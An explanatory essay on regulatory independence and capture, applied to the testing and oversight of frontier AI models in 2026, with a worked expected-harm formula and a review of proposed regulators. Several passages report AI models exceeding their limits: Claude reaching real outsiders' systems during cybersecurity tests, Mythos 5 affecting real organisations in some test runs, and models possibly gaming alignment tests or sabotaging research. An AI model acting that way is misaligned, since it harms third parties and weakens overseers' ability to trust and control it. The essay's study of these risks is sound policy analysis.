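# Regulatory independence and the governance of increasingly capable AI

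## What it means for a regulator to be independent

Regulatory independence is a public authority's capacity to form its own judgement about the companies it oversees, and to act on that judgement, without being steered by those companies or by the politicians above it. Governments have granted it in varying degrees to central banks, competition authorities, drug agencies, and telecoms and energy regulators. Oversight of artificial intelligence is newer. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and various public and private bodies examine those models for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

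The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016). The report defines a regulator as a body with statutory authority to impose obligations through legal tools such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. Several of the bodies that test frontier models fall outside that definition because they cannot impose obligations. Their independence still matters because ministers, legislators and the companies act on their findings.

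### Independence as a property of judgement

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) divides independence into two parts. An agency has to form its own preferences and be able to turn them into decisions. It can have either part without the other. If the staff of a testing agency conclude that a new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, but a minister stops them from publishing, they have formed their own judgement but cannot act on it. If the same staff can publish whatever they like, but know only what the developer chose to show them about the model, their judgement is not quite their own, even though nobody is pressuring them. Both parts are matters of degree, since every agency works among ministries, firms and courts and takes some of its views from them.

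The companies a regulator oversees can undermine its independent judgement. They offer officials their next job, fund research that officials read, and often know the technology better than anyone in government.

A regulator can also lose its independence to the government in power, which usually has a say in the regulator's leadership and budget and may prefer one finding to another for reasons such as an election, a trade dispute or a race with a rival country. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

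The remaining danger is that a regulator relies on evidence or tools supplied by others, which can happen without pressure or bad faith from anyone. One example is DualChem, a test released in October 2026 that consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for public and private customers, developed it with the same Commerce unit. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This arrangement is sensible for an agency short of staff, but an official who reads a DualChem score is relying in part on a private firm's choices about which questions to ask and how to grade the answers. If those choices skew the score,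 they will skew the official's conclusion in the same direction, and without a second test the error may go unnoticed.

Gilardi and Maggetti write that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that politicians can easily influence should be hard for firms to influence. This seems right only when politicians and firms want different things. If a government's economic or military plans depend on the success of AI companies, an agency that obeys the minister may also be serving the industry.

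### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection the law gives an agency. Gilardi scored it from statutes, looking at the position of the agency's head and board, its relation to elected politicians, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Actual independence is how far the agency follows its own judgement in practice. Maggetti estimated it from signs such as how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with politicians or industry, and how much outsiders influence its budget and regulations.

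Maggetti compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their actual independence from politicians, and found that the first accounted for about 5% of the variation in the second. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The sample is small, and the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with either no relation or a strong one. The figures therefore do not prove that legal protections are useless, but they are a good reason not to infer an agency's behaviour from its founding law. The OECD likewise notes that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one that is a separate body.

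Neither kind of independence makes a regulator good at its job. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and substantial powers, and Gilardi and Maggetti considered it independent both on paper and in practice. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

### Independence and accountability

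An independent regulator still answers to others. In the OECD's division of labour, elected governments set policy goals and the regulator makes the decisions that serve them. Parliament can question the regulator and rewrite its mandate, and courts can overturn its rulings. The regulator is still independent under these checks, provided that nobody dictates its finding in a particular case.

The OECD therefore asks whether influence is due or undue, and the answer depends largely on the channel. Some governments send their regulators a formal statement of expectations. This can clarify who is responsible for what, but it does harm if ministers use it to suggest outcomes on technical questions that the regulator should decide. According to the OECD's summary, only a quarter of the regulators surveyed received such a statement. Similarly, a regulator that never consulted companies would know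 less and probably write worse rules, but a strong lobby can use a consultation to delay or block decisions against its interest.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and against those of the public. Most accounts start with a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

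In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Only the state can coerce, and he listed four things an industry may want from that power: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. He thought most industries would prefer barriers to cash. Oil import quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, and they avoided this under the quotas. He believed voters would have rejected the scheme in a direct and informed vote, but a democracy cannot poll everyone on every issue and has to leave such choices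 to representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Limits were tighter in states with short rail hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, and looser in states where many farmers owned trucks or the highways were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The pattern fits his theory well, but it is not purely interest-group politics, since a public-spirited engineer would also consider highway quality. The railways gained by using rules on another industry to limit competition.

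Stigler's account left open how influence gets inside an agency. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later work on that question, much of which uses a model with three tiers, a legislature, a regulator and a firm. In the standard version, the legislature cannot see the firm's true costs, so it relies on a regulator who sometimes can. A firm with low costs profits if the regulator keeps quiet, and will pay for silence up to the amount it would lose from disclosure. The payment can be a bribe or a good job a few years later. The firm has a reason to pay only because the regulator can sometimes discover its costs. The review also covers lobbying through information, threats, and influence over committees.

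Many scholars now use the definition of regulatory capture from Carpenter and Moss's edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as the consistent direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own "intent and action" (quoted in Wallach's review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). The definition therefore excludes an agency that favours an industry by accident or out of its own convictions.

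Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation at all. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Abolishing the regulation may therefore make sense when capture is strong, but would be a mistake when it is weak. In ProMarket, an economics publication, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest by looking at the statutes a legislature has passed and asking whether policy has drifted from their intent. This helps less with frontier AI in the United States, where federal testing rests largely on voluntary agreements and there are few statutes to consult.

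In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in AI policy as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. An official mistake that no company influenced is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good rule. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think US AI policy was captured by this standard.

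Anyone who alleges that a regulator has been captured has to show what a good decision would have been, because capture and a sound decision that suits the industry can involve the same meetings and produce the same result. Suppose developers press a testing agency to retire a published set of questions because models were trained on the answers and the scores are no longer meaningful. If the agency agrees, it gives the companies what they wanted, but the public also gets a better test. If instead the test still works and the companies want it gone because their models did badly on it, an agency that gives way has been captured.

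Wei and colleagues also describe "information capture", in which companies shape what policymakers know by setting the agenda, managing what they release or overwhelming officials with material. An agency's dependence on a company's data, even if it lasts for years, becomes capture only when the company uses it to obtain a policy that harms the public.

### The usual protections

Legislators have a fairly standard set of devices for protecting a regulator's judgement.

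| Protection | How it works | Main threat it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | The head or board serves for a set number of years, ideally longer than an electoral cycle | The government of the day |
| For-cause protection | The government may dismiss officials for neglect or misconduct, but not over policy | The government of the day |
| Multimember boards | Several people decide together, often with terms that end in different years | The government of the day; companies that might win over a single head |
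| Own revenue | Fees or levies pay for the agency, so that a minister cannot punish it through the budget | The government of the day |
| Hiring rules | The agency picks staff on merit and can pay enough to keep experts | Political patronage; reliance on outside expertise |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials must wait before they take a job in the industry | The companies |
| Powers to demand information | Companies must hand over data, documents or access | Reliance on what companies choose to supply |
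| Duties to publish | The agency must make its evidence and reasons public | Hidden pressure from companies or ministers; errors in supplied evidence |
| Court review | Judges can strike down decisions that lack a legal basis or adequate reasons | Pressure from companies or ministers; misuse of power by the agency itself |

Some of these protections work against each other. Fees free an agency from the annual budget round but can leave it dependent on the industry that pays them. The OECD concluded that the source of the money matters less than who decides how much the agency needs and how it spends the money. For agencies funded by taxes, it found that multi-year budgets protect independence better than annual ones. Cooling-off periods, which were mostly two to three years for agency heads and board members in the OECD's survey, can discourage people with industry experience from taking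 these posts. The posts may then go to civil servants, who may be more open to pressure from ministers. Over half of the regulators surveyed placed no restrictions on what their professional staff did before or after the job.

For-cause protection is now much weaker in the United States. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck it down for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, but preserved it for the Federal Reserve, as the law firm Paul Weiss explained in a memo on the two rulings.

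Most of the devices in the table deal with people who want something from the regulator. Fewer address the regulator's reliance on evidence that others supply. The power to demand information only partly solves this problem, because officials still need the skill and tools to check the data a company gives them.

### Who judges frontier models in December 2026

The main federal tester of AI in the United States is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (Nextgov, 2025) described as a shift towards the commercial potential of AI. In 2026 President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence",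 and by October the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at NASA.

CAISSI cannot compel anything. Its tasks include voluntary agreements and standards, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed agreements with it that allow models to be tested before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

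Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models too, but has no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from developers and fine them under the EU's AI Act. In the US, the powers of state bodies depend on state law. California's attorney general, for example, can seek penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to publish the safety framework the state requires. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research cannot compel developers to do anything, and depend on them for any access beyond what the public has.

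## Why independent judgement matters more as AI becomes more capable

The bodies that examine frontier models would face pressure from companies and ministers even if the models stopped improving. The argument from capability is that each improvement makes a distorted judgement both more likely and more harmful.

### How capability raises the stakes

Wrongly approving a model does little damage if the model can barely write working code, but it could kill people if the model can break into a hospital's network or help someone make a pathogen. A body with no power to refuse a model, such as CAISI or AISI, makes the equivalent mistake when it finds an unsafe model safe enough. Wrongly refusing a safe model also does more harm as models become more capable, because people go without a better tool for drug research or for fixing security flaws.

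As AI becomes more capable, the gap between what developers know and what officials can find out also widens. Companies often use their most capable versions internally before any release, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts this internal use among the least governed parts of the industry. Outside evaluators, including national AI safety institutes, often get less access than a company's own testers. More staff and better access would narrow the gap, but developers lack some of the answers too. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test only means that training taught the model to game the test. Without a decisive test, officials have to weigh arguments, and the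 company that built the model will usually have the best-prepared ones.

More money is also at stake in each release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such deals are ordinary business. Even if they are, a company with commitments that large loses a great deal of money for every month that a regulator holds back its next model. It also has a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour. Another complaint concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude broke into outsiders' systems. The company wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. Amodei agreed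 that the company could have handled the letter better.

As AI becomes more capable, governments become customers and promoters of the firms that build it. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A government that sees AI this way will be reluctant to let its own testers delay a domestic model. If its armed forces also want to buy the model, testers who have doubts about it answer to the same president as the department that wants it.

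The last pressure is time. Mehta proposes safety requirements that adjust to recent growth in AI capabilities, measured over "weeks to a few quarters" rather than the cycles of several years used in banking rules. A regulator with three weeks to examine a model will probably rely on the developer's own test results, even if nobody asks it to.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows what this leaning costs. Suppose a developer is about to release a dangerous model, and fails to notice the danger with probability *d*. A regulator that judges for itself fails to notice it with probability *r*. In a share *c* of cases, however, the regulator merely repeats the developer's conclusion, because of pressure, haste or reliance on the developer's data. The probability that both miss the danger is then

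*P* = *d*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*)

The developer must first miss the danger, which happens with probability *d*. For the regulator to miss it too, it must either copy the developer's mistake, with probability *c*, or judge for itself and make its own, with probability (1 − *c*)*r*. The share *c* is a crude measure of correlated error, the tendency of two checkers to make the same mistake. It could also rise if both sides use the same AI tools for checking.

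The numbers below are invented, with *d* at 0.2 throughout.

| Regulator | *c* | *r* | Both miss | Expected harm if a miss costs $1 billion | Expected harm if a miss costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and well informed | 0 | 0.2 | 4% | $40 million | $400 million |
| Well informed but half dependent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Independent but ill informed | 0 | 0.7 | 14% | $140 million | $1.4 billion |

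Dependent judgement triples the chance of a joint mistake, from 4% to 12%. For each dangerous model, this adds $80 million in expected harm if a miss does $1 billion of harm, and $800 million if greater capability raises that harm to $10 billion.

In the bottom row, a regulator that always makes up its own mind but overlooks 70% of dangers does worse than one that copies the developer half the time. With these numbers, full independence is better only if the independent regulator misses fewer than 60% of the dangers put in front of it. The cost of dependence is *dc*(1 − *r*) times the harm, so it shrinks as the regulator's own judgement gets worse, because copying then displaces less good judgement. If the harm grew tenfold while *r* rose from 0.2 to 0.92, dependence would cost the same $80 million as before. Greater capability therefore strengthens the case for independence only if officials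 can more or less keep up with the technology.

The 20% for *d* is made up, but developers do miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan overlooked a further set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across these transcripts in August, while assembling material to share with METR, the private evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The need to show evidence to an outsider led to the discovery of the fourth incident, although METR did not find it. Because the formula treats *d* as fixed, it leaves out this benefit, as well as the chance that a developer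 becomes careless because it counts on the regulator to catch its mistakes.

Wrongful refusals are a much larger omission. The formula covers only dangerous models, but a regulator that copies the developer also never refuses a safe model that the developer wants to release. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous and a miss costs $10 billion. Dependence then costs an average of $8 million per model reviewed. Suppose also that the independent regulator wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, the half-dependent one refuses 5%, and each such refusal costs the public $200 million in lost benefits. The independent regulator's extra refusals then cost about $9.9 million per model reviewed, which makes independence slightly worse overall.

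If greater capability multiplied the harms and the lost benefits by the same factor, independence would still cost more than it saved, and the gap would be wider. Advocates must therefore also argue that the worst harms will grow faster than the benefits lost to delay, or will be harder to undo. The claim that they will be harder to undo seems right, since nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas a regulator can reverse a refusal the next month.

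The formula also treats each model separately. Mehta notes that a way around one company's safeguards may work on similar systems at other companies before any of them can respond, so missing one weakness could let several dangerous models through.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR published a judgement of this kind about real models. It assessed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company had released in August and which covered its models as of mid-July. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend, for example by quietly sabotaging the company's research. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little expected harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's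 behaviour. It added that its safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions.

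METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring, even without being lobbied.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and it put much less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

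One can believe that a model will not cause a catastrophe because it is unable to, because it has no inclination to, or because someone would stop it. METR relied mostly on inability, a reason that weakens with each new model. Its agreement would therefore lapse if models improved while training and safeguards stayed the same.

It is also getting harder to establish what a model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving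 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledged, as a limitation of its own argument, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Experience can fill some of the gap, but only once a model is in use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that has to decide before release does not have this evidence.

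The October review appeared about two months after Anthropic's report, and more than three months after the date for which the report assessed the models. METR's list of publications shows that it evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, between the report and the review. A verdict that depends on the models having limited capability can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI takes over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version of a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes METR's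 main conclusions about risk but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Independence makes the most difference in such cases, because a developer and a disinterested official should read a clear test result the same way, but their interests may decide how they read an ambiguous one. As models become more capable, a growing share of the important evidence seems to be ambiguous.

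Not everyone considers METR disinterested. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, citing social ties between the two staffs and Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access. In the formula, METR's *c* may well be above zero, but it is hardly close to one, given how harshly the reviewers criticised Anthropic's reasoning.

### Doubts about the argument

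The most developed doubt is about how quickly AI's capabilities will have consequences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, took the same view earlier and compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, the harm from a wrong approval grows more slowly than the models' abilities, and officials have time to notice and correct their mistakes. The case for an independent AI regulator would then closely resemble the case for one in any other important industry.

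This is persuasive for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before a model changes how it treats patients. A criminal with a model that is good at hacking needs none of this, and neither does a model that misbehaves on its own. In 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the runs are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they show that a model can do harm before it is released or adopted.

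Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. These results offer some reassurance to a regulator worried about AI running its own research, although METR's finding on the early warning threshold gives reason for concern. They offer no reassurance about cyberattacks, where success is easy to verify because an attacker either gets into a network or does not.

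Their argument for resilience is harder to answer. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to invest in resilience, meaning its ability to withstand AI's harms. If a rival will release a similar model within a month, refusing the first one prevents only a month's worth of harm. The $10 billion in the table should then be much smaller, and so should the cost of dependence. I see no good reply for a regulator that can only refuse models.

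Independent judgement is useful whether or not anyone can stop a release, because hospitals, banks and software companies preparing their defences need an honest account of what the models can do. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, so their view is better read as an argument about what regulators should do than as an argument against having independent ones.

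Sinha objects to the language of the debate, arguing that both the panic over rogue synthetic minds and the utopian hype misdirect public concern and derail policy. The case for more independent judgement as AI becomes more capable does not depend on such language, since even a somewhat better hacking tool would raise the harm from a wrong approval. But Sinha's warning still applies to what a regulator chooses to examine. If presidents and company leaders decide which dangers count, officials may study those dangers with complete integrity and neglect the rest.

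AI may also eventually become too capable for independent oversight to work at all. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more extreme case than company regulation, in which a superintelligent system holds governing authority. Rost argues that people can hold an authority to account only if they understand it well enough to assess its performance. When the cognitive gap becomes too wide, checks that once worked separately fail together because they all depend on that understanding.

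Something similar could happen to AI regulation. Judges, legislators and journalists cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, so they need someone outside the company who can. If no such person exists, they have to take the developer's word, and in the formula *r* approaches one and independence has no value. The reviews of 2026 suggest that we are not yet close to this point, since three people working from a single document could find serious weaknesses in Anthropic's case. But the tasks that did not reveal the limits of Mythos 5 suggest that outsiders are becoming less able to evaluate frontier models.

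## The case for a regulator protected from both companies and politicians

Few people outside the frontier developers can evaluate a frontier model, so it matters who can overrule or dismiss the government's evaluators. One option, used in central banking, is to leave technical decisions to experts whom neither the companies nor the government of the day can remove for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

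### Why protect the experts

A developer that orders computing power today may not release the resulting model for a year or more, so it has to guess what the rules will be by then. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) argues that companies can cope with stable rules they dislike, but cannot plan if each new president may rewrite the rules or a sitting one may change them as a favour.

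Some Democratic senators think the United States already has this problem. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Warner's office called the administration's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office asked the administration to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and argued that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use American models.

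An independent regulator may also benefit the public by being more consistent. A government can sincerely promise to hold back dangerous models, then make an exception when a domestic company has such a model ready to release and a rival country is close behind. Economists make a similar argument for independent central banks, since a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Regulators whose jobs don't depend on elections have less reason to give in to these pressures.

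Mukunda goes further and writes that "even a bad regime is better than an unstable one". This is doubtful for frontier AI, where a regulator has to revise its tests often because last year's may be useless. But it should always demand the same amount of evidence, whoever built the model.

Mukunda cites a Pew survey in which about 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. An expert agency might earn more trust, but the survey doesn't show this, since people who distrust the government may also distrust its experts. His aviation example is more persuasive, because it shows that a company that weakens its regulator can lose the trust of its customers as well as the public. Boeing lobbied for a more relaxed regulator, and after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, travel sites let customers avoid its aircraft.

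The experts must also be free to deliver bad news. Protecting the head of the agency isn't enough, because more junior staff do the testing. In February 2026 the Trump administration completed Schedule Policy/Career, a policy that lets it remove dismissal protections from 50,000 career civil servants in posts that influence policy. Opponents are challenging it in court. Mukunda warns that a technical employee could lose their job for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe. The policy may also make such people harder to hire. By his figures, the government has to attract researchers who could earn $1.5 million a year elsewhere to jobs that pay $150,000, so it relies on offering them work that matters.

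### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sketches a possible design for such an agency. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is certain that the United States needs one now, but calls his 16 notes on its design "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative".

| Feature | Sunstein's position |
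|---|---|
| Several members (he suggests five) and a chair | Sees a good argument for it, in principle |
| Independence from the president | Sees a good argument for it, in principle, but notes counterarguments and doubts that Congress has the power |
| Authority to investigate and find facts | Endorses |
| Regular disclosures and reports from companies | Endorses, with safeguards |
| Civil penalties | Endorses, with court review |
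| Authority to make rules | Endorses, under the usual procedures and with court review |
| Emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats | Endorses, "probably" with court review |
| Cooperation with similar bodies abroad | Endorses, in consultation with other parts of the government |
| Weighing costs and benefits when making rules | Leaves open |
| Duty to consult officials such as the Secretary of Defense in certain cases | Leaves open |
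| Report on risks within 90 days of its creation | Leaves open |
| Funding by AI companies | Leaves open |
| Licensing | Leaves open |

Sunstein is firm about most of the commission's powers but much less firm about what would protect it. If the companies don't fund it, Congress probably will through an annual budget, which gives politicians a regular opportunity to punish it. A duty to consult the Secretary of Defense could also expose the commission to pressure, even though it wouldn't have to obey, because the Secretary may be a customer for the model under review.

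Whether to require licences may be the most important open question, because the answer determines what a regulator can do when the evidence is ambiguous. In October 2026, for example, METR's verdict on Anthropic was that the risk was probably low but that the company's report could not confidently rule out misalignment. Under a licensing system, a regulator who reached that verdict could refuse a licence until the company produced a better case. A regulator with only emergency powers would have to show an imminent or catastrophic threat, and that verdict would not have been enough. Licensing therefore gives independent judgement more force, but it also makes wrongful refusals more likely.

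### Proposals from ControlAI and the Senate

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives a firm answer on licensing. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent national regulators with three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.
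- Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations per second. A centre exactly at that limit would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train a model at the first threshold, so the rule would cover facilities well below the size that frontier developers use.
- Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a licence too, with automatic approval if they don't significantly increase its capabilities.

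The regulator would also enforce prohibitions that apply even to models below the thresholds. These would ban superintelligent systems, systems without a robust argument for their safety, systems that can escape their designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Developers already use models in their research, so the last ban alone would give the regulator great influence over how they work. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

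ControlAI calls these regulators independent, but its plan doesn't specify who would appoint the board, who could dismiss it or who would fund it. This is a serious gap because the more power a regulator has over companies, the more a company or a president gains by controlling the people who run it.

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the US Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Senator Ted Cruz objected, so the attempt failed. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill.

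The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a separate bill introduced in July, shows how little protection a board may get. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, which also houses CAISSI. Five senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. Members would serve for up to three years, renewable once, with no minimum term and no for-cause protection against removal. Soon after appointing a member, the Secretary would decide whether that person should have access to classified information, and anyone refused access would lose the seat.

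The July bill offers some protection against companies but very little against the government. Board members would elect their own chair, vote on who fills vacant seats, disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of decisions that would directly benefit their employers. But the board would only work out which capabilities count as dangerous and recommend good practice. Developers would have to give their models to the National Security Agency 21 days before release, and the agency's security guidance would be voluntary.

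Much of the campaign for AI legislation also emphasises independence from companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. The letter doesn't discuss how to protect officials from the White House when they write those standards.

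### "Complete independence" in the European Union

European Union data protection law has a much stricter model. Since 1995 it has required the national authorities that oversee the use of personal data to act with "complete independence". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, worked out what this means in three cases that the European Commission brought against member states.

In Germany, state governments oversaw the authorities that regulated companies' use of data, and could cancel and replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies, and that state oversight just ensured that they followed the law. In Commission v Germany (C-518/07, 2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the EU's independence requirement. An authority that knows a government can overrule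 it may adjust its decisions beforehand, which the Court called "prior compliance". The Court also said a government might side with a company because it is the company's partner or customer, wants access to its data, or wishes to help a firm that matters to the local economy. Governments have much the same reasons to be lenient with frontier AI developers.

Austria had gone further and forbidden anyone to instruct the members of its data protection commission, but it still lost Commission v Austria (C-614/10, 2012). The member who managed the commission's daily business was a federal official whose career a superior could influence. The commission's staff worked for the Federal Chancellery, a government department that the commission was supposed to supervise, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all of its work. The Court required that the arrangements for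 staff and money leave the authority free to make its own decisions, though it did not require a separate budget.

Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. In Commission v Hungary (C-288/12, 2014), the EU Court of Justice accepted that a country may reorganise its regulator, but held that it must let the person in office serve the full term. If governments could end terms through reorganisation, every commissioner would have a reason to please the government. The ruling came less than six months before the term would have ended, so it did not stop Hungary from having the regulator it wanted in the meantime.

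The Court's test is useful because it is based on the opportunity for pressure, so nobody has to prove that a minister intervened in a particular case. CAISSI and AISI would both fail it because each is part of a government department.

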